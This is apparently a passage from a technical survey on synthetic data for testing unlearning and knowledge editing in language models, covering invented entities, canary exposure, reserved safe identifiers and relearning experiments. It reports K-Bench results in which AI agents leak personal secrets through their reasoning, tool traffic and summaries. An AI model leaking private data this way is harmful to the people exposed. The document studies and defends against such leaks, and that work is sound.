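FAME includes an invented actor named Monica Hughes, born in 1987. A real Monica Hughes, born in 1925, wrote science fiction for young readers in Canada. Such matches are hard to avoid when a program combines common first names with common surnames. The data set may then attach an invented address or scandal to a real person, and the model may already have learned something about the name in training.

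An experiment with PISTOL suggests that a known name can change the result. Qiu and colleagues took the group that had 45 contracts and replaced one of its companies with the investment bank Goldman Sachs. With gradient ascent, the score for removing the target got worse on all three models, with the largest change from 41.6 to 56.3. They attribute this to the bank's many connections in the pretraining text.

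PISTOL's names avoid matching real people or companies because they are random letters, as in Empblq LLC or Jkeq Cyfz. But they look unlike the names in a real deletion request, and a model has to process them as strings of fragments. bioS uses three-part names drawn from a pool of 160 million combinations. These look more natural than PISTOL's and are less likely to match a real person than a first name and surname alone.

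Before using a name, an experimenter should search for it online in quotation marks, both alone and with the invented profession, and should also check company names against business registers. Before training the model on the invented facts, the experimenter should ask it several times where the person was born and what they are known for. If the answers stay the same, the model's earlier training data may include a real person with that name, and the experimenter should choose another.

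A search can't find every real person who might match an invented one, so invented people should have ordinary lives. If a match is missed, a false birthplace does little harm, but a false criminal conviction could do a great deal.

### What an edit does to a structured world

An invented world can also show what an edit does inside a model. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) built one from 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged all of them in three circles, each in a different random order. A fact states which entity is one, two, three or four places to the left or right of another in a particular circle. This gives 24 relations, eight for each circle.

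The training text consisted of random walks through these facts, alternating between guests and relations. A small two-layer transformer learned to recall 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the evening. It could also infer facts missing from its training text, such as that Al sits one place to the left of Bo if it had learned that Bo sits one place to the right of Al. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the model's internal states for the guests, the states formed a ring in the same order as the seats.

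They then used the editor ROME to change one fact at a time. The distance of an edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. To measure the distortion, they calculated

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

where D is a table of the distances between the internal states of every pair of guests, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is zero if the edit leaves all the distances unchanged.

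| Distance of the edit | Fall in recall, in percentage points | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 places | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 places | 75.4 | 27.3 |

These figures are for an evening whose facts ROME was supposed to protect. It was damaged about as much as the edited evening, although the seating on one evening reveals nothing about the seating on the others. After distant edits, plots of the internal states no longer showed a clear ring, a loss that Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average.

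To see whether this happens in ordinary models, they tested a real cycle, the months of the year. In an unedited Llama model, the internal states for the months form a ring, as do those for the days of the week. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, to change Llama 3 8B's answers about months, so that January plus eight months became August, July or June instead of September. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring became more distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning exam. They report similar results for Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

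Few of the exam's questions can depend on the calendar, so the loss of accuracy shows that the damage went beyond the edited facts. It is less certain that the distortion causes this loss. More distant edits produce both, but Nishi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that one causes the other. The 36 edits made at each distance also rewrote much of what the model knew about month arithmetic, so a single edit to an isolated fact would probably do less damage.

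The distance of an edit is a setting to fix in advance when building an invented world, because two editors can look very different if one has to move each answer by one place and the other by three.

### A worked example: 100 invented towns

Suppose an invented country has ten provinces, 20 rivers and 100 towns. Each province contains two rivers and ten towns. Each river has five towns on it and never leaves its province. Every town has a twin town, chosen at random, and a founding year drawn at random from 1100 to 1599. A short program can generate all of this, and four of the towns might look like this:

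| Town | Province | River | Twin town | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veskmoor | Ostrivale | Ulvery | Plinstock | 1312 |
| Ondrelby | Ostrivale | Ulvery | Tharrowick | 1547 |
| Plinstock | Kelmarch | Dornequill | Veskmoor | 1188 |
| Tharrowick | Kelmarch | Dornequill | Ondrelby | 1421 |

Each row contains four triples, such as (Veskmoor, in province, Ostrivale), so the whole country has 400.

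#### Sentences and questions

The experimenter writes about ten training templates for each relation and keeps the test questions separate.

| Relation | Example of a training template | Test question | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province | The courts of [province] hear cases from [town]. | Which province is [town] in? | 10% |
| River | Boats reach [town] along the [river]. | What river flows through [town]? | 5% |
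| Twin town | Schools in [town] exchange pupils with its twin, [twin]. | Which town is [town] twinned with? | About 1% |
| Founding year | Settlers founded [town] in [year]. | When did [town] begin? | 0.2% |

The answer should come at the beginning of some sentences and at the end of others. Each sentence should also name the town, so that the model associates the fact with the town and not with the previous sentence. Ten templates per relation, with the four sentences in any order, give 10⁴ × 4!, or 240,000, possible descriptions of each town.

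The program also creates 20 extra town names that do not appear in the training text. A model should get about two of their provinces right by guessing. It would get six or more right by chance only about 1% of the time, so that score would suggest that something reveals the answers, such as most names ending in "-by" being in the same province.

#### How a removed fact leaks

Some facts about this country follow from others. If Veskmoor is twinned with Plinstock, then Plinstock is twinned with Veskmoor. If two towns are on the same river, they are in the same province.

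Suppose the forget set contains the provinces of ten towns, each on a different river, and the retain set contains the other 390 facts. The model unlearns that Veskmoor is in Ostrivale, but it retains the facts that Veskmoor and Ondrelby are both on the Ulvery and that Ondrelby is in Ostrivale. Anyone who asks for those facts can infer Veskmoor's province, and the model may infer it too. The same inference works for all ten towns, so the model could get all ten provinces right, where guessing would get one.

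Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a definition that covers this problem. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost, and R the rules that connect facts. Ω(K \ U, R) is everything that follows from the facts that remain. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

The model can meet this condition for Veskmoor's province by also forgetting which river Veskmoor is on, so it forgets two facts in total. If it still knows Veskmoor's river, it must also forget either the province or the river of each of the other four towns on the Ulvery, for a total of five facts. Forgetting Veskmoor's river does less damage. Forgetting the river as well as the province for all ten towns increases the forget set to 20 facts and leaves 380 to keep.

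*Making LLMs Truly Forget (2026)* contrasts this with the ripple effects of editing. After editing a fact, an experimenter looks for other facts that should change as a result, whereas to unlearn a fact, the experimenter has to look for the facts from which someone could reconstruct it.

Partial clues also raise the guess rate. If the model forgets only Veskmoor's river and still knows its province, it has two rivers to choose from instead of 20, so the guess rate is 50% instead of 5%. The definition does not count this as a leak, because the province does not determine the river, but an experimenter who expected 5% might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

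An experiment that removes whole towns must also remove the facts about their twin towns that name them. Ten towns have 40 facts of their own. If none of the ten are twinned with each other, their twins have 10 such facts, so the forget set needs 50 facts and the retain set has 350.

#### Choosing the reference model and a control

A reference model trained without the ten province facts can still infer them from the ten river facts, so correct answers are not a failure if the aim is only to remove the influence of the province facts. Where the aim is to remove the knowledge itself, the reference model must be trained without the river facts as well.

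To tell inference from failed removal, the experimenter can build a second country with the same names and templates but assign towns to rivers regardless of province, so that a town's river gives almost no information about its province. If the model still outputs the ten provinces in both countries, the method has not removed them. If it outputs them only in the original country, it is probably inferring them from the rivers.

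Wu and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 other facts and 48 rules. Under one rule, for example, if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is also hers. They tried to unlearn one relationship at a time with four methods on four models. On average, no method removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. Unlearning a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts, so unlearning is much harder in densely connected worlds than in the towns.

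The rules can also come from outside the invented world. *UIPE (2025)* pairs facts about 12 invented people with others that a model can infer through common sense. For instance, if a training sentence mentions Veskmoor's fishing fleet, the model can infer that the town is near water even after it has forgotten the river. Machine-written prose can include such clues without the experimenter noticing, which is another reason to prefer templates.

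#### Choosing what to keep and what to edit

The retain set should include facts at different distances from the target. Founding years aren't connected to anything else, so if Veskmoor's founding year disappears along with its province, the method has damaged the model's knowledge of the whole town. *GONE* applies a similar idea to real facts, keeping only those whose answers are more than three steps from the forgotten answer. Ondrelby's province is a harder test than a founding year, because it is the same kind of fact as the target and has the same answer.

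The towns can also test editing methods. Moving Veskmoor to the other river in Ostrivale changes one fact, while moving it to the Dornequill should also change its province to Kelmarch. After the second edit, the model's answers should also put Veskmoor and Plinstock on the same river. Ten edits of each kind can show whether an editing method has trouble with the new fact itself or with its consequences.

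## Making synthetic secrets

A synthetic secret, such as a made-up door code or password, is a simpler target than an invented town because it usually has no connections to other facts. It is also an exact string, so an experimenter can search a model's output for it and can measure how much training has raised its probability, even if the model never outputs it.

### The canary method

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced canaries, random strings planted in training data to measure memorisation. Companies were training text-completion models on private messages, and nobody had a good way to measure what those models might reveal. To show that the risk was real, Carlini and colleagues first added one sentence containing a US social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model, with about 600,000 weights, on the combined text. When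 they typed "My social security number is 078-", the model completed the number.

A single completion does not show how strongly a model has memorised something. The canary method measures this in four steps:

1. Fix a format, such as "The code for the archive room is" followed by six digits.
2. Draw the six digits at random.
3. Plant the finished sentence in the training data, once or many times, and train the model as usual.
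4. Calculate the probability that the trained model gives to the planted sentence and to the same sentence with every other code, then rank them. Rank 1 is the most probable.

The ranking is necessary because a probability alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. A model gives a line from a nursery rhyme a higher probability than a random password, even if only the password was in its training text. The other codes are a fair comparison because they differ from the planted one only in being absent from the training data.

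Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

The unit is the bit, and each halving of the rank adds one bit. A six-digit code has 1,000,000 candidates, which gives these scores:

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

If the model ranks the planted code 1,000th, someone who tries codes in that order will find it after 1,000 guesses. Without the model, the search would take about 500,000 guesses on average.

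A model may not output a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one experiment, the planted sentence "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most probable first digit was 0, so a model that always picks the most probable next token would have got the first digit wrong. Experimenters should therefore report both the exposure and whether the model outputs the secret.

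### Telling memorisation from luck

An unplanted code can also get a high exposure by luck. Carlini and colleagues show that exposure equals −log₂ of the probability that a random candidate ranks at least as high. The chance that a random unplanted code reaches b bits is therefore about 2^−b. For a six-digit code, reaching 10 bits takes rank 976 or better, which has a probability of 0.000976. With 20 unplanted codes, the chance that at least one gets there is

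1 − (1 − 0.000976)²⁰ ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. A threshold of 14.3 bits, which corresponds to rank 50, lowers the chance to 0.1%. The calculation holds even if the model prefers certain digits, provided that the experimenter drew every code at random. It fails for codes that people make up, because they tend to choose dates and patterns that a model may rank highly without having seen the code.

Every experiment should include some unplanted codes, drawn in the same way as the planted ones but never used in training, as a baseline for successful unlearning. The median exposure of unplanted codes is 1 bit, so the planted codes should also have a median near 1 bit after unlearning. If the planted codes all fall to 0 instead, they are at the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who reads the list in reverse will find them first.

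Scoring a million sentences is slow with a large model. The experimenter can instead rank the planted code against a random sample, but the sample size limits the exposure score. With 100 alternatives, exposure cannot exceed 6.7 bits. Carlini and colleagues also avoided this limit by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of sampled candidates and estimating how much of the curve lay beyond the planted code's score. With either method, exposures from candidate sets of different sizes are not comparable.

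The number of copies needed depends on the training data. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary that occurred four times. In Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, a canary that occurred 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only about 10 bits. It is safest to plant several canaries at different frequencies and measure their exposure before unlearning them. Otherwise, a canary that the model never memorised would count as a success for the unlearning method.

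### Values that cannot belong to anyone

A random door code for an invented building is harmless, but a random telephone number may belong to a real person. An experiment that plants such a number has the same privacy problems as one that uses real personal data.

The social security number in Carlini and colleagues' example, 078-05-1120, once belonged to a real person. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer printed its secretary's number on sample cards, thousands of buyers used it as their own, and the government eventually cancelled it. The number is safe to use now, but a familiar example copied from another source might still belong to someone.

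Standards bodies and regulators set aside values for examples and fiction. The internet ranges come from numbered standards documents called RFCs.

| Secret | Safe values | Who sets the rule | Candidates | Highest possible exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or web address | Any address at example.com, example.net or example.org, or under a name ending in .example, .test or .invalid | RFC 2606 | No practical limit | No practical limit |
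| Network address, older type (IPv4) | 192.0.2.x, 198.51.100.x and 203.0.113.x | RFC 5737 | 768 | 9.6 |
| Network address, newer type (IPv6) | Addresses that begin with 2001:db8 | RFC 3849 | 2⁹⁶ | 96 |
| Telephone number in one US area code | 555-0100 to 555-0199 | North American Numbering Plan Administrator | 100 | 6.6 |
| London telephone number | 020 7946 0000 to 020 7946 0999 | Ofcom, the UK regulator | 1,000 | 10.0 |
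| US social security number | 666 followed by any six digits | Social Security Administration | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

These rules change, so an experimenter should look up each range on the issuing body's website before generating any values, and record the date. Until 2011, many opening digits of social security numbers were unused, so a careful programmer could have treated them as safe. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random and made most of those opening digits available. Numbers that begin with 9 are never social security numbers, but they are still unsafe because the US tax authority issues taxpayer numbers in that form. Safe ranges can also expand, as in 2024, when RFC 9637 added a second, larger range of IPv6 addresses for documentation.

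Some of the reserved ranges are too small for a good canary. With only 100 telephone numbers, the chance that at least one of 20 unplanted numbers ranks first is 18%. A simple solution is to put the random part in a larger space, such as an email address. Six random letters and digits before "@example.com" give about 2.2 billion candidates and a maximum of 31 bits.

Long random passwords need no reserved range because they are so unlikely to match real ones. A published formula determines the last digit of a payment card number from the other digits. If the experimenter chooses a wrong last digit, the number will fail the check that shops use and should not match a real card.

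### Why generated values need checking

Many experimenters use a generator such as Faker, a Python library that makes up names, addresses and numbers. Its names need the same checks as those of any invented person, but its numbers can be a bigger problem. These experiments need identity numbers from ranges that are never issued. A generator of realistic numbers is designed to produce ones that pass a validity check, so it uses only the ranges that authorities do issue.

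Using a language model to make up secrets is riskier still, because it may reproduce a real telephone number or email address memorised from its training data. A program should therefore draw the secret at random, as with invented people. Another program should scan the text the model writes around the secret, because the model may have added a signature with another telephone number.

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, took several of these precautions. They wanted to study records of security flaws in the computers of Brazilian universities and government bodies, but could not share those records. They built an artificial copy of 70,951 records using a public database of software flaws, Faker, and network addresses reserved for documentation or usable only inside private networks. They also excluded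 all 9,556 flaw identifiers that occurred in the real records.

One planted hostname shown in the paper ends in rnp.br, the domain of Brazil's academic network, so a computer with that name could exist. Using the same pattern under an invented name ending in .example would have avoided this risk.

The experimenter should also run the ranking on the unmodified model before training. If a value already has a very high exposure, it may have appeared in the pretraining data, and the experimenter can easily replace it with a new random draw.

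### Random or realistic secrets

Reserved values are safe, but they may be unusually easy or hard to memorise. Kapelinski and Kreutz tested this with 20 planted identifiers, some from documentation ranges and others chosen to look like those of a real network. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for three passes over data containing ten copies of each identifier, then ranked each identifier against 100 similar ones.

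In three of the four models, exposure was 0.6 to 1.0 bits higher for the realistic identifiers, while the fourth showed little difference. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest that documentation addresses are common in pretraining data, so models assign them all about the same probability, while realistic hostnames contain rarer combinations of tokens. Part of the difference may come from the type of identifier, because the realistic group included hostnames, which the models memorised more strongly than network addresses. Even so, an experimenter who used only documentation addresses might underestimate how much a model memorises from real network records.

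Fully random codes did much worse in their second experiment, which replaced every identifier in the records with a label and eight random-looking characters, such as IP_ADDRESS_6975bab4. Without any other privacy protection, average exposure was 3.5 to 5.0 bits for the original identifiers but only 1.0 to 1.6 bits for these codes. A code that was never planted would average about 1 bit. This may be because the training data was full of other codes in the same format. Such codes would be useless for an unlearning experiment, since the model had hardly memorised anything to remove.

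#### What the model has to predict

Random codes can also be very easy to memorise. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that how easy they are depends largely on how the training example presents them. Its experiments fine-tuned models on pairs of an input and a reply, with the loss computed only on the reply. The reply always contained the secret code. The input also contained it in some runs, and in others had the word "redacted" in its place. In all the tests described here, the code was left out of the model's input.

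GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, was trained to classify bank customers' questions. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances when the code was visible in the input, but reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances when it was hidden. A model that reads screenshots gave the same result with longer codes. Exposure reached the maximum after four appearances with the code hidden, but was only 1.4 bits after 128 appearances with the code visible.

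The models given the code in their input had learned to copy it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B always copied the new one. When they disguised the code, for example as binary digits, exposure was usually between the two extremes, even though the input still contained all the information needed to work out the code.

In real conversations, a customer often gives an account number in a message and the reply repeats it. If an experimenter copies that layout, the model may learn to copy the number from the message and memorise almost nothing, so even a useless unlearning method will seem to work. Leaving the secret out of the input gives the method something to remove. It also makes memorisation stronger than in many real conversations, so the experimenter should say which layout the data set uses.

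The score also depends on when a code appears in training and how often the other codes appear. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, moving eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8 bits. The effect can reverse when the training steps get smaller towards the end of the run, as they do in many training recipes. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every planted code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when other codes appeared more often.

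The secrets to be removed and those to be kept should appear equally often and be spread evenly through the training data. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups after unlearning may have existed beforehand.

#### Rare values

A random choice of secrets can also miss the people hardest to protect. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on real emails from the energy company Enron. They unlearned a random 1% of the training emails, then repeated the experiment using copies of those emails with the area code of every phone number changed to 484. This code occurs once in the full collection, while the Houston code, 713, occurs 135,307 times.

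The leakage score measures how much better an attacker could identify the unlearned emails as training data from the unlearned model than from a reference model. A score of zero means that the attacker did no better after unlearning than after retraining. After one unlearning method, SCRUB, the GPT-2 score was 0.167 for the original emails and 0.251 for those with the rare code. Leakage was at least 20% higher with rare values in most combinations of data set, model, method and attack. Exceptions included gradient ascent on Llama 2, where the score was further from zero for the original emails under two of the three attacks.

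"Minority" in the paper's title means any group that shares a rare value. The experiment did not compare ethnic or social groups. The conclusion is still useful because people with unusual names or addresses have as much right to deletion as anyone else.

The data set is a poor model for new work, though, because it consists of real people's emails, and changing an area code can turn one person's telephone number into a stranger's number in Pennsylvania. For a harmless version, researchers could give 190 invented customers fictional numbers in one area code and ten customers fictional numbers in another, then compare unlearning for the two groups. There would be too few fictional numbers to serve as the secrets, so each customer would also need a random account code.

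These results favour random values in text that matches the real case, including its layout and its share of rare details.

### K-Bench: secrets outside the weights

Canary tests look for a secret in the model's weights. Many models now work as agents, which reason in steps, call other programs and read the results before they answer. An agent may find a secret in its instructions or in a company database, and may reveal it somewhere other than in the final answer. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark for this situation.

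Yu and colleagues used Faker to generate 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, home address, occupation and employer. The task is to forget 1,000 of them and keep the other 4,000. They do not report checking the profiles against real people, so anyone who reuses the data should check them.

Each experiment puts the secret in only one place:

- the model's weights, through fine-tuning
- the prompt, in a block of 50 short biographies
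- a collection of text passages that the agent can search
- a database in which the agent can look up a person's record

The agent has three tools and may take up to six steps. The benchmark then searches six channels for the secret: the agent's reasoning, its tool inputs, the tool traffic including results, the passages it retrieves, its final answer, and a summary that the experimenters request afterwards. Finding the secret in any channel counts as a leak. The channels overlap, but this does not inflate the total because each question counts only once.

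#### What tests of the final answer miss

Before any unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B leaked the requested secret on the following shares of questions:

| Where the secret was | Leak in the final answer | Leak in any channel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Prompt | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| Text passages | 20.3% | 60.2% |
| Database | 83.2% | 85.5% |

The additional leaks came almost entirely from the summary when the secret was in the weights, and from the tool results when it was in the text passages.

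In the last three rows, the agent leaked on 22% to 86% of questions, while the tests from TOFU and from MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, detected almost no leakage. Those tests are run on the model without its prompt or tools. Their result was correct for the weights, which had never contained the secret, but it doesn't show that the whole system was clean. Deleting the record from the prompt or database can fix such a leak, but changing the weights cannot.

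Yu and colleagues also tested eight commercially hosted models with secrets stored outside the weights. Every model leaked secrets from every storage place, on 16% to 100% of questions. Six of the models return their reasoning as text, and when the secret was in the prompt, it appeared in that reasoning on at least 75% of questions.

A method that hides a secret in one channel may leave it exposed in another. StaR, which filters the agent's reasoning, reduced leaks in the final answer from 83.2% to 46.3% when the secret was in the database. The secret still appeared in the tool results as often as before, so the overall leak rate did not fall.

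#### Twenty unlearning methods

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues tested twenty published methods for removing knowledge from weights. This time the secret was only in the weights, where these methods should work best. They ran each method on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, and calculated

K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in retained answers) × (1 − added agent failures)

The leakage term gives partial credit, for example when the agent reveals the city but not the street. The score multiplies the three terms, so a method cannot score well by making the agent useless.

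No method was shown to remove the secret. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent failed to finish properly on at least half of the questions about either the people to forget or those to keep. The method with the highest K-Score differed by model: FLAT on Llama (0.763), RMU on Mistral (0.726) and LoKU on Qwen (0.743). An experiment on a single model would therefore have given a misleading ranking. A high K-Score does not prove removal, because FLAT's score on Llama was higher than the 0.669 of a reference model that had never seen the secrets.

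The high failure rate is partly due to the experimental setup. The untreated Llama agent already failed on about half of the questions. Many methods also train on plain questions and answers, which can make a model lose its ability to use tools. All methods had the same training budget instead of individually chosen settings, and ten implementations differed noticeably from the published versions. Yu and colleagues accept that their results neither confirm nor refute each method's original test results.

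A broken agent can easily look like a success. In one control, the agent ran with extra weights that had never contained the secret, and the secret was placed in the prompt, text passages or database. The agent stopped with a formatting error on 92.8% of questions and leaked nothing.

In another check, the model itself had to choose the right value from four options. After being trained to reply "I don't know", the Llama agent rarely leaked anything, but it also failed on 98% of questions. The model still chose the right value 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the reference model, so the secret must still have been in the weights. The 11% is below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the wrong options were values the reference model had learned about other people.

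#### Leaking someone else's secret

The most successful approach, ECO, scrambles the person's name in the question before the model processes it. It scored 0.911 on Mistral and 0.920 on Qwen. These scores are optimistic because Yu and colleagues gave ECO the exact deletion list, while a real system would have to recognise the people on it. ECO also doesn't change the weights, so the secret remains in them.

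When the secrets were in the text passages or the database, ECO had a worse side effect. With the name scrambled, most of the agent's answers were about a different person and gave that person's true address, occupation or employer. K-Bench counts these answers as successes because it checks only for the secret the question was about. When Yu and colleagues also counted the secrets of other people on the deletion list, ECO's leakage roughly doubled, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

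These mistakes harmed nobody because the people were invented, but in a real system the agent would have given a stranger's home address to whoever asked. An experimenter who has the full list of synthetic secrets can catch this kind of leak by searching each output for all of them.

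## Harmless skills and rules in place of dangerous ones

A list of facts is a poor stand-in for a dangerous capability, because a capability has no exact wording that an experimenter can search for in a model's output, as a made-up door code does. Researchers have instead used whole languages, arithmetic and ordinary biology. A refusal needs a different stand-in, because it is a rule about when the model uses its abilities.

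### Korean and multiplication

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied how easily models regain skills that have been removed. They trained two small models from scratch. One, with 100 million weights, learned from a billion tokens each of English web text and Korean, and the aim was to remove the Korean. The other, with 300 million weights, learned arithmetic alongside English text, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each model, they also trained a reference model without the skills to be removed.

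They first approximated the best possible result of ordinary unlearning by training each original model to copy the output probabilities of its reference model until the two behaved almost identically. Then they retrained both on the forget set for 500 steps, tried ten step sizes, and recorded the fastest recovery. The original models regained Korean and multiplication much faster than the reference models learned them. Much of the skill must have remained in the weights, although the models' answers didn't show it.

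A model that started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, a process called distillation, relearned about as slowly as the reference model. In practice nobody has a perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead distilled models trained with three ordinary unlearning methods. One of these, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forget-set text. MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Retraining quickly undid the removal, but after distillation into a fresh model the skills came back far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as in the reference model.

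Distilling into a fresh model costs about as much as the original pretraining. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damage follows the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the noise. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the reference model did and used 60% to 80% of the computing power.

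The study's harmless stand-ins only partly predicted the result on a test closer to the hazard. On WMDP, the proxy questions about weapons knowledge, UNDO again slowed relearning in a model with 2 billion weights. But it no longer clearly beat other methods, and the model's score on the general exam MMLU fell by about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the larger model too little after damaging it. Repairing the small models at α = 0.6 had taken 20% to 35% of their pretraining data. For the larger model, the researchers lacked the original pretraining data and had the resources to train on only 0.015% as much. At α = 0.6, the larger model scored only 25% on MMLU after the repair, no better than guessing, so they had to use a gentler setting, α = 0.25.

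The tests on harmless skills therefore predicted the direction of the effect but did not reveal its drawback. A small model that the experimenters trained themselves is easy to repair whatever it has to forget, so the failure to reveal the drawback may have little to do with Korean or multiplication being harmless.

### Spanish and biology

Another approach prepares for removal during pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for the target and deleted that part afterwards. Their method, SGTM, treats the training text in three ways:

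- Text labelled as the target changes only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the experimenter sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The first target was Spanish, in a 64-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. The reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. Because Shilov and colleagues knew the language of every story, they could mislabel some on purpose. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model ended up knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled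 material had leaked into the rest of the model. Filtering out only the labelled stories would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

The second target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text used to train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. This time the labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained real errors whose locations were unknown. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

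| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Loss on related fields | Loss on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 350 | 38% | 5% |

The last two columns express damage as wasted computing power. A figure of 67% means an ordinary model would have reached the same performance with 67% less training. The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because the training time they freed went to other subjects. A model that learned biology normally and then unlearned it with RMU relearned it in only 50 steps.

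SGTM also made the model worse at general knowledge than either filter did, and a weaker model might learn everything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with partly trained filtered models that had the same general performance. SGTM still resisted relearning about as well as the weak filter, but its model regained biology knowledge faster at first, so part of the removal was probably shallow.

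The SGTM paper describes its work as a proof of concept. The models were too small to give meaningful answers to questions like those in WMDP, and biology probably made up a larger share of the training text than dangerous material would. SGTM also has to be used from the start of pretraining, so it can't be applied to existing models.

### How overlap causes damage

The biology experiment damaged the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry much more than its knowledge of history. This is likely because biology shares more of the model's internal structure with medicine and chemistry, but the amount of shared text or the removal method could also be responsible. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) separated these explanations in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by keeping the text and the unlearning methods fixed and changing only the model.

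They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million weights, and used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They wanted SGTM only for its side effect of making the model's internal states for biology less like its states for other subjects, so they didn't delete the reserved weights. By all three measures they used, this separation grew with the share of training that used SGTM, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

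They then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods. They stopped each run soon after the model became worse at biology than one trained without biology articles, since any further loss would be damage and not forgetting. Comparing the models at the same amount of forgetting gave these results:

| Unlearning method | What it does | Damage to retained subjects in the least separated model, relative to the most separated |
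|---|---|---|
| WGA | Gradient ascent, mostly on tokens the model predicts confidently | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | Disrupts internal states on biology text | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | Trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times as much |

The WDR difference is within the margin of error. WGA again did about four times as much damage to knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment in the least separated model. None of the methods was set up to protect these subjects. RMU's results were too close together to rank.

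Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too, but their result is still the most direct evidence available that overlap inside a model makes unlearning more destructive. A target that barely overlaps with its neighbours will probably make a method look less destructive than it would be on dangerous biology. The size of the correction depends on the method, because the effect was much smaller for WDR than for the other two.

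### Choosing between the stand-ins

| To remove | To keep | Border | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | Sharp: the script identifies nearly all of it | Some knowledge of the world, but few words |
| Spanish stories | The same stories in English | Sharp: the experimenters made the translations | Plots and characters |
| Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | Sharp: every question has one operation | Numbers, question formats and some of the arithmetic |
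| Biology | Other Wikipedia subjects | Blurred: many medical articles contain biology | Vocabulary, facts and methods |

A language is the best target for finding errors in a new method. Text is plentiful and can be labeled by language with certainty, and a method that can't remove Korean from a model that also knows English is unlikely to do better on a harder target. But removing a language doesn't remove what the model learned from text in that language. A model trained on Korean text about volcanoes may still be able to answer questions about them in English, so language experiments provide little evidence about whether a method can remove a field of knowledge.

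Harmless targets can also hide a common fault in the data. When Lee and colleagues first tried WMDP's own forget and retain documents, their methods met the training objective but often failed on the test questions. They suspected that the two collections differed in superficial ways, so a method could learn to react to a document's style instead of its subject. To fix this, they rewrote both collections as questions and answers. An experimenter using Korean and English would never notice this fault, because the superficial difference between the two is the target.

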